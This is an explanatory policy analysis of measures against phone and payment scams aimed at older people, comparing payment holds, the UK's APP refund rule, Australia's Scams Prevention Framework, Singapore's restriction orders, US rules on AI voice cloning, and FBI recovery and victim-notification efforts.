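Firms tend to introduce holds together with other controls, so it is hard to measure what holds achieve alone. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK payments regulator paid for, describes one company that began holding high-risk payments and also added new detection software, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money. The company's losses were about half of what it had forecast, but a forecast is a weak comparison.

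A trusted contact is someone the customer names in advance, whom the firm may call if it suspects fraud. FINRA requires brokers to ask customers for one. The contact gets no control over the account. A broker's call to a daughter would break the secrecy that scammers demand, without the victim having to disobey a scammer posing as a lawyer. But this works only if the customer has named someone and the money leaves through the firm that has the name on file. It could also backfire if the contact is the person taking the money. No published trial seems to have measured how much money trusted contacts save.

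Bank tellers can ask what a large withdrawal is for, but scammers prepare victims for the question. The San Diego network told one victim to say she was investing in property. Tellers may learn more by asking whether anyone has told the customer to keep the payment secret. Training seems to help. In 2019 Virginia Tech researchers evaluated BankSafe, AARP's course for bank staff, and found that trained employees saved about 16 times as much money as untrained ones. That ratio is uncertain because a few large withdrawals can account for most of the money saved.

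Shop assistants have a harder job because they have only a few seconds with a stranger. A scammer who wants gift cards sends the victim to a supermarket to buy them, then asks for the numbers on the back. Some US states require shops to display warnings beside the cards, and Maryland requires them to train staff. Notices alone probably do little, since people in the shopping-area experiment gave out bank details despite a warning on every page. The largest losses also mostly involve other payment methods.

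Limits on cryptocurrency machines apply even when nobody has noticed the lie. From January 2024, California barred machine operators from taking more than $1,000 a day from one customer. At that rate, Sharon Brightwell would have needed 15 days to pay her $15,000 through one operator's machines, and a relative could have found out during that time. But a victim can get round the limit by using several operators, and a scammer can ask for payment by courier instead. No study seems to have measured the limits' effect on losses.

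Scams that use couriers are the hardest for a bank to stop. The FBI received about 725 complaints in 2025 about couriers who collected cash or precious metals, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. A victim who buys gold may be paying a legitimate dealer, so the bank would find nothing wrong by checking who receives the money. It would have to notice that the purchase is unusual for that customer.

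### The UK's refund rule

US law generally makes a bank refund a transfer that a thief made without the customer's permission, but not one that the customer was tricked into making. The UK calls the second kind an authorised push payment, or APP. Since 7 October 2024, payment companies there have had to refund most victims of APP scams.

The victim's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It then recovers half from the company that received the payment. This was the larger change for many banks, because a bank that held a criminal's account generally paid nothing before.

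A bank can refuse a claim if the customer did not take enough care, for example by ignoring a specific warning. It can't use this exception, or deduct the £100, if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The definition of vulnerability depends on personal circumstances, not age, and banks apply it so differently that some judged 2% of claimants to be vulnerable and others 38%.

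Frontier Economics compared the rule's first year with 2023. After adjusting for a summer peak in scams, it estimated that annual losses through Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, were about 21% (£73 million) lower.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
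| Share of losses that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses to international APP scams | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Losses through payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |

The rule applied to every company at once, so there was no control group. The main evidence that it caused the fall is that the companies with the highest rates of incoming fraud beforehand improved most. The top five cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this would have happened anyway, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average and some of these companies already had weak controls. But cuts of more than half at all five are hard to put down to chance, and companies told the evaluators that the rule had driven their spending on prevention.

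Despite the fall, the trade body UK Finance reported more APP scam claims in 2025, because it counts claims when banks close them and many were for investment scams that began before the rule. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of payment, and only if victims reported them within six months, so its estimate provides little information about long-running investment frauds.

The share of losses refunded also depends on which losses are counted. The 65% covers nearly all domestic APP scams, including many that the rule excludes. The regulator's figure is higher, at 88% (£316 million over 18 months), because it covers only claims that banks accepted as eligible (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The share of all losses refunded ranged from 21% to 94% across companies, partly because of differences in record-keeping.

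Scammers may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as international transfers. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are outside it too, though losses through them were already growing before 2024. Frontier Economics estimated the rule's annual benefit as follows:

**£73 million less fraud − £44 million to £56 million in extra costs for payment companies = £17 million to £29 million**

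Allowing for scams that victims had not yet reported would add £18 million. Blaming the rule for the whole rise in international scams would subtract £39 million, leaving a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The financial benefit is therefore small or uncertain, though the estimate leaves out the distress that victims avoid. The estimate also assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule, but Frontier Economics thinks it would probably have grown.

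The rule doesn't cover victims who hand cash to a courier. A US version would directly cover only the roughly one-fifth of large impersonation cases in which older victims paid by bank transfer, and fewer if it excluded transfers abroad.

### Do refunds make people careless?

The case for making banks refund victims is that banks can do more than their customers to prevent fraud. A bank sees millions of payments and can spot an account that suddenly receives money from strangers, while a frightened customer sees only their own payment. A bank that bears the loss also has a reason to spend money on detection. UK evidence supports this. Companies that had not signed an earlier voluntary refund code faced the biggest new costs under the mandatory rule and were more likely to report major changes. One said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment".

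Customers who expect a refund may take less care or invent scams to claim one. The Australian Banking Association raised the concern about carelessness over Australia's plans in *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), saying that new rules should still encourage people to take sensible steps.

UK banks have refused about 3% of claims (2% in early 2026) because the customer took too little care. They refused 0.2% as fraudulent. The Payment Systems Regulator concludes that people have not become significantly less cautious.

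These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure what banks decided, and banks told the evaluators that carelessness is hard to prove. One company refused more than a quarter of claims for carelessness, while others refused none. Only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed. People can't become careless because of a rule they have never heard of, so a better test will come if awareness grows. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reported another survey in which refunded victims said they felt more vigilant, but that doesn't show how people who have never been scammed behave.

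Refunds are more likely to encourage carelessness in some scams than in others. Someone who buys a suspiciously cheap phone from a stranger knows there is a risk, and the prospect of a refund could persuade them to go ahead. A grandmother who believes she is paying her grandson's bail doesn't think she is taking a risk, so refunds are unlikely to have much effect on family emergency scams. The number of scam payments in the UK rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in purchase and advance-fee scams, where carelessness would be most likely to show. Scammers who split one payment into several could also have caused the rise.

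### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. A company that fails to do so can face a penalty of up to A$50 million per breach, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) notes that victims will be able to sue for damages.

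A UK victim doesn't have to show that the bank did anything wrong, but an Australian victim would generally have to show that a company broke its duties. That is harder for an 85-year-old who can't know how the phone company screens calls. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* says a free complaints service will handle disputes. In May 2026 the government proposed automatic refunds for losses under A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026). That would help many online shoppers but not most people who pay a courier. Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, so there are no results yet.

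The Australian approach has an advantage because a phone scam passes through a phone company before it reaches a bank. Some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed criticised the UK rule for putting the cost on payment companies even when the scam began on a platform or a phone network.

Since 1 July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to stop people from sending their own money to scammers, as the Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). An officer who reasonably believes that someone is about to send money to a scammer can order the major banks to block the person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. The officer must first have tried other ways to convince the person that it is a scam. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of about six months. The person can appeal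 to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

Singapore's police had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They lifted one early because the person was no longer at risk. Two reached the maximum length and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people asked for access to money for daily expenses, and the police approved every request. An MP asked about milder limits, such as a cap on transactions, but banks said these would need major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritise them.

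The answer to the MP leaves out how much money the orders saved and whether the two people whose orders ran out then paid the scammers. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, but so few orders can't explain much of that drop. The police credit other measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation scams.

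| | Who acts | What triggers it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Payment companies refund the victim | An eligible bank transfer to a scammer | Losses about 21% lower |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms must prevent scams | A company's failure to take reasonable steps | None until 2027 |
| Singapore | Police restrict the victim's accounts | Reasonable belief that the person will pay a scammer | 12 orders in seven and a half months |

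### What US law covers

The US telephone regulator, the FCC, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bans most calls that use an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. Using an AI voice to call strangers is therefore usually illegal, even if everything said on the call is true, and recipients can sue for $500 or more per call.

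The ruling followed robocalls to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Biden's voice. The FCC fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, and a phone company that had carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC could reach both because they were in the United States. A fraudster in a compound in Cambodia is much harder to identify and already risks up to 20 years in prison under US wire fraud law, so the threat of an FCC fine adds little. The ruling is more useful against American telemarketers and the phone companies that carry their calls, but even there it is legally weaker since the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law.

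An FTC rule that took effect in April 2024 bans impersonating a government agency or a business. It lets the FTC ask a court for civil penalties and for money to repay victims. The rule covers callers who pose as Medicare officials or Microsoft technicians, but not a caller who pretends to be someone's grandson.

When the FTC issued its rule against impersonating government and businesses, it proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether to cover companies, including AI companies, that supply tools they know or should know impostors are using. The agency was still taking submissions on the proposal in December 2024 (*Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, 2024), and it consulted again in September 2026. The provision on tools would probably matter more than the one on impostors, because posing as a grandson to steal money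 is already fraud, while a company that sells voice clones without a real consent check may be breaking no specific federal rule.

Congress has considered closing the same gap. The 2026 Senate Aging Committee report says no federal law specifically prohibits making an AI replica of a voice for fraud. It recommends the NO FAKES Act, which would make it unlawful to create or host a replica of someone's voice or likeness without their consent and let victims sue. Prosecutors can bring charges without such a law when they catch the caller, as the Montreal case shows, so its main effect on fraud would be on the companies that make and host the clones.

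The report's other recommendations on fraud deal mostly with policing and help for victims. One bill would require the FBI to write a national strategy, because at least 13 federal agencies have a role in fighting scams. The GUARD Act would pay to train local police to investigate elder fraud and trace cryptocurrency. A third bill would create a single website for reporting scams and give each victim a tracking number. A fourth would restore a tax deduction for theft that Congress restricted in 2018. Some victims now owe tax on retirement savings they withdrew and gave to a scammer.

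Committee staff from both parties wrote the report, but the committee did not formally adopt it. The bills on fraud were still proposals when the report appeared in 2026. None of its recommendations would require banks to hold suspicious payments or refund victims, the measures best supported by evidence from other countries.

### Arrests and frozen payments

Police can reach call centres abroad when the local authorities cooperate. The FBI worked with Indian police on 13 operations in 2025 that led to about 175 arrests. In one of them, in December, Indian police arrested six people near Delhi over a network that had posed as tech support staff and US agencies and taken over $48.7 million from more than 600 Americans. In San Diego in November, the FBI and other agencies targeted a network with more than 500 suspected or confirmed US victims and arrested 19 people.

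Arrests have not stopped the growth in complaints. The FBI received about 80,200 complaints about tech support and government impersonation in 2025, up 50% from about 53,400 in 2024. There might have been more without the arrests, and better reporting may explain some of the rise. But a call centre can replace its staff faster than police in two countries can build a case.

The FBI can also try to freeze money before criminals move it on. Its recovery team contacts the receiving bank and any bank the money has gone to next. In 2025 the team froze 58% of the money in the 3,900 cases it took up. In the 642 cases with victims aged 60 or over, it froze about half the money, $32.9 million of $65.4 million.

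Those cases were only 0.3% of older people's complaints to the FBI that year, and the frozen money was about 0.4% of their $7.7 billion in losses. The team mainly handles bank transfers, so it can do little about cash or gold that a courier has already taken. Victims who sent a bank transfer have the best chance of recovering their money if they call the bank immediately, then report the fraud to the FBI with the account details.

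### Operation Level Up

Since January 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has tried to reach victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud while the scam is still going on. By the end of 2025, agents had notified more than 8,100 people, 77% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates the savings at $511 million.

FBI agents start with the digital wallets that criminals use to collect money. Most cryptocurrency payments appear on a public ledger, so agents can trace the people who paid into a wallet and call them, according to *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025). Supervisory agent Julia MacBeth described the calls as an attempt to "disrupt everything that they believe is true". Agents never ask for money, and they give people a way to verify the agents' identity.

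The FBI's annual report doesn't explain how it estimates savings. Any estimate has to be a version of this:

**savings = people reached × chance that the call stopped them paying × amount they would otherwise have sent**

Nobody can observe the last factor. Agents can ask victims what they were planning. One was about to cash out $750,000 in retirement savings, and another was about to sell her house and invest $500,000. But plans can change, and some victims would have run out of money or realised what was happening when the fake trading platform refused a withdrawal.

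The FBI's estimate of total savings averages about $63,000 for each person notified, or about $82,000 if only the 77% who were unaware would have sent more money. That is plausible for this kind of fraud, but if a quarter of those people would have stopped on their own before paying again, the savings would be about $383 million.

The FBI could better measure the effect of its calls to victims. If agents find more victims than they can call at once, they could call them in random order and use the public ledger to compare how much those already called and those still waiting go on to send.

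The scammers in Level Up cases usually make contact by text message, social media or dating app, and an FBI official put the typical victim's age at 30 to 60. Level Up is therefore not evidence about phone fraud, and its evidence is not mainly about older people. Its method would also be hard to use against family emergency scams. An investment scam can last for months and leaves a public record of payments, while a family emergency scam may be over in an afternoon and end with a stranger driving away with the cash. A bank that sees an unusual withdrawal is better placed than the FBI to call and warn the victim.

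### The right to spend one's own money

Agents in Operation Level Up tell people the facts and leave the decision to them. Holds and Singapore's restriction orders go further, because they stop people from using their own money.

A short hold on a payment is easy to defend. A grandmother who sends bail money wants to help her grandson, not a criminal, so a delay of a day or two helps her do what she would choose if she knew the truth. But holds also delay genuine payments. If one in 20 held payments were a scam (an invented figure), banks would delay 19 genuine payments for each scam payment they held. That is tolerable for someone buying a used car, but not for someone who could lose a house purchase because of it. Frontier Economics found limited evidence so far of serious harm from extra checks in the UK, which seem to apply mainly to riskier payments and to customers who may be vulnerable.

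Automatic limits based on age are much harder to justify. Perhaps 0.5% to 0.8% of Americans aged 60 and over lose money to phone fraud in a year, so limiting everyone that age would restrict about 125 to 200 people for each victim. Older Americans also don't seem to lose money to fraud more often than younger ones. Banks can protect older customers by looking for unusual payments, without treating age as a sign of incompetence.

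Some of the difficulty disappears if people choose their own safeguards while they are well. A customer could name a trusted contact, set a low daily transfer limit or ask for a day's delay on large payments to new recipients. Any later restriction would then come from the customer's own earlier decision. The people most at risk may not sign up, though, because low scam awareness often comes before any diagnosis.

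The remaining cases involve people who have heard the evidence and still want to pay, like the 82-year-old who sent more than $900,000 to a woman he had met online. A 72-hour hold would not have changed his mind. A restriction order might have saved much of his money, but only by putting the police in charge of his spending. In September 2026, when Singapore's parliament debated wider powers to disable scam-linked accounts, MPs worried about innocent people losing access to their money, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). One of them, Gho Sze Kee, warned that the authorities could act on suspicion alone. Appeals against restriction orders now go to the head of the police force that issued the orders, but an independent court could hear them instead.
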